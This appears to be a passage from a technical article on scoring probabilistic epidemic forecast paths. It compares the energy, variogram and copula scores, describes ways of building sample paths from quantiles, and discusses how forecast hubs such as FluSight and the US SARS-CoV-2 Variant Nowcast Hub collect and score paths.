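The four forecasts in the running example are single curves. If each team was certain of its curve, the spread term is zero and the energy score is the distance between the predicted and observed paths. The last column shows the differenced score calculated from the logs of the counts.

| | Energy | Variogram, p = 0.5 | Differenced energy | Differenced energy, log counts |
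|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 175 | 400 | 73 | 0.44 |
| Overshoot | 311 | 200 | 144 | 0.37 |
| Parallel | 72 | 4 | 28 | 0.18 |
| Zigzag | 65 | 32 | 114 | 0.66 |

The energy score ranks Zigzag first despite its false peaks. For a single curve over four weeks, the score is exactly twice the RMSE, so it doesn't depend on the order of the errors. A path score can detect incorrect dependence between weeks in a probabilistic forecast without rewarding the shape of a single curve.

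The variogram score ranks Parallel above Zigzag and Overshoot above Flat, which suits a reader interested in the trend. But a forecast of 240, 210, 170 and 120 would get a perfect 0 because the differences between its weeks have the right sizes. That forecast shows admissions falling every week, when they doubled.

The differenced energy score also ranks Parallel above Zigzag. On ordinary counts it ranks Flat above Overshoot, because Overshoot overstates the weekly changes by more than Flat understates them. On log counts, the changes are growth rates, and the order becomes Parallel, Overshoot, Flat and Zigzag. The average errors in week-to-week growth in the previous section gave the same order, but only for single curves. The differenced energy score also works for forecasts with uncertainty and stays proper, though zeros and misreported counts are still a problem.

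### How well does the energy score detect wrong links?

The energy score has a reputation for changing little when a forecast gets the dependence between its values wrong. That reputation comes from a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu, who simulated pairs of normally distributed variables. Alexander and colleagues report that the energy score in that study changed by only 7% even when the variables were perfectly correlated and the forecast treated them as uncorrelated. In the two-week example, treating B's weeks as independent raises the energy score by 21%, from 35.4 to 42.7, but that example has only two possible values a week and an extreme dependence between the weeks.

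Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that the size of the change alone is a poor guide to whether a score can separate good forecasts from bad ones, because that also depends on how much the gap in scores varies between forecasts. Suppose one team's energy score is worse than another's by an average of 2 points over 64 independent forecasts. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4, its standard error is 0.5 and the result is very unlikely to be chance, but if the standard deviation is 40, the standard error is 5 and the same gap could easily be chance. Using a statistical test of such gaps, they found that the energy score detected errors fairly well, including errors in dependence.

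Alexander and colleagues reached a less favourable view of the energy score. They fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, then used each model in turn to generate the "true" data. Overall, the variogram score with p = 0.5 identified the right model better than the energy score did. However, they forecast eight prices or rates one day ahead, rather than one quantity over several weeks.

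Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect of linking dates, using forecasts from three pretrained models on 14 datasets. They kept the simulated values for each date the same and changed only which values belonged to the same path. With 100 paths, using past data to link the dates improved a variogram score for pairs of dates by 22% compared with independent dates, but improved the energy score by less than 3%.

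The energy score improved by a smaller percentage than the variogram score, as expected, because it also includes errors in level, which rearranging the values can't remove. Both scores improved on all 14 datasets, so the energy score's response was small but consistent. This supports Ziel and Berk's argument, though a count of datasets is not a significance test.

Four of the datasets were UK COVID-19 series. For forecasts of new weekly counts up to eight weeks ahead, linking the dates and the three series in the data improved the variogram score by 33%, the energy score by 5% and the CRPS of the highest value by 20%. The gain for the highest value matters most for planning, and it comes without changing the forecast for any single week.

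Ziel and Berk also propose scoring the dependence between weeks separately. Their copula score replaces each value with its position in that week's distribution, such as the 90th percentile, and compares the pattern of positions. In their simulations, it strongly separated models with the right dependence from models with the wrong dependence. But the theory requires the true distribution for each week, which nobody knows for an epidemic, so an evaluator has to use an estimate.

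An evaluator could avoid the problem by taking the log score of the whole path. If admissions go from 50 to 150, forecast B gave that path a probability of one half, for a score of −0.69, and forecast A gave it a probability of zero. However, the log score requires the probability of the exact path, and a set of 100 simulated paths will almost never contain the observed one.

### Building paths from quantiles

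A hub that holds only quantiles can't calculate any of these path scores without assuming how the weeks are related. One option is to draw each week independently. Another is to use the same percentile in every week, so that a path at the 90th percentile in week 1 stays there. In the two-week example, the second method always produces forecast A. A team that believed B would get an energy score of 64.6 instead of 35.4, even though its quantiles were perfectly accurate.

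Yao and colleagues measured how much this choice matters on 94 forecasting tasks. Their combined path score is 0 for a simple forecast that repeats past seasonal values, and higher is better. They turned the same quantiles from the model TimesFM-3 into paths in several ways. The score was 0.47 when each path stayed at the same percentile throughout, 0.49 when dates were treated as independent, and 0.54 when the dependence between dates was estimated from each series' past. PathFM, which produces its own paths, scored 0.55, but its lead over the best version of TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant.

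They also rearranged PathFM's own values, as Choi and colleagues did with other models. The score was 0.552 with the original paths, 0.532 with links between dates estimated from past data, and 0.467 with the dates treated as independent. Any score calculated date by date would be identical for all three.

Estimating the links from past data is therefore a reasonable substitute when paths are missing. Even a fixed, strong correlation between neighbouring dates gave most of the gain in Choi and colleagues' test. But past data are least useful early in an epidemic, when they are scarce. With only 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.43 and TimesFM-3 with estimated links scored 0.40, a larger gap than with long histories. And if a hub adds the same kind of link to every team's quantiles, it can't credit a team whose model predicted a turn by linking the weeks differently.

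### Hubs that collect paths

The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, which launched in October 2024, asks teams to estimate the share of infections each variant causes in each state. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* that teams give daily shares from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it. A probabilistic submission contains 100 samples, each of which can cover all days and states together.

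The hub scores these samples with the energy score. The true shares are unknown, so the hub uses each sample to simulate how many sequenced specimens would belong to each variant, then compares the simulated counts with the observed ones. The energy score suits this task because the shares must add up to 1, so a team that overestimates one variant has to underestimate another.

The hub collects paths through time, but it calculates the score separately for each state and day, so the only links the score measures are those between variants. If a team shuffled its 100 samples independently on every day, its expected score would stay the same, even though its smooth curves would turn into noise.

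During the first season, two teams submitted samples that the hub could score this way. Outside California, one of them had a relative energy score of 0.99, so it performed almost the same as the baseline. In an earlier retrospective test, reported in *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) compared 12 statistical models with a baseline over two years of weekly predictions. The models had better energy scores than the baseline, especially in places with more data.

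FluSight's optional pilot of path forecasts comes closer to what scoring a trend requires. Its 100 paths for each location are enough to calculate every path score in this section except the log score of the whole path.

The extra storage and computing time are modest. For a four-week forecast, 100 paths take 400 numbers, compared with 92 for the usual 23 quantiles per week. PathFM generated 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on one graphics processor, while the quantile model Chronos-2 took 22 milliseconds to produce nine quantiles.

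A hub can't measure small risks precisely from a limited number of paths. If an event has a true probability of 5%, an estimate from 100 independent paths has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The number of paths can also affect the score. The same PathFM model's combined score rose from 0.534 with 32 independently drawn paths to 0.554 with 2,000. A hub that let teams choose how many paths to submit would give an advantage to those that sent more, unless it corrected for the difference. FluSight avoids this by requiring exactly 100.
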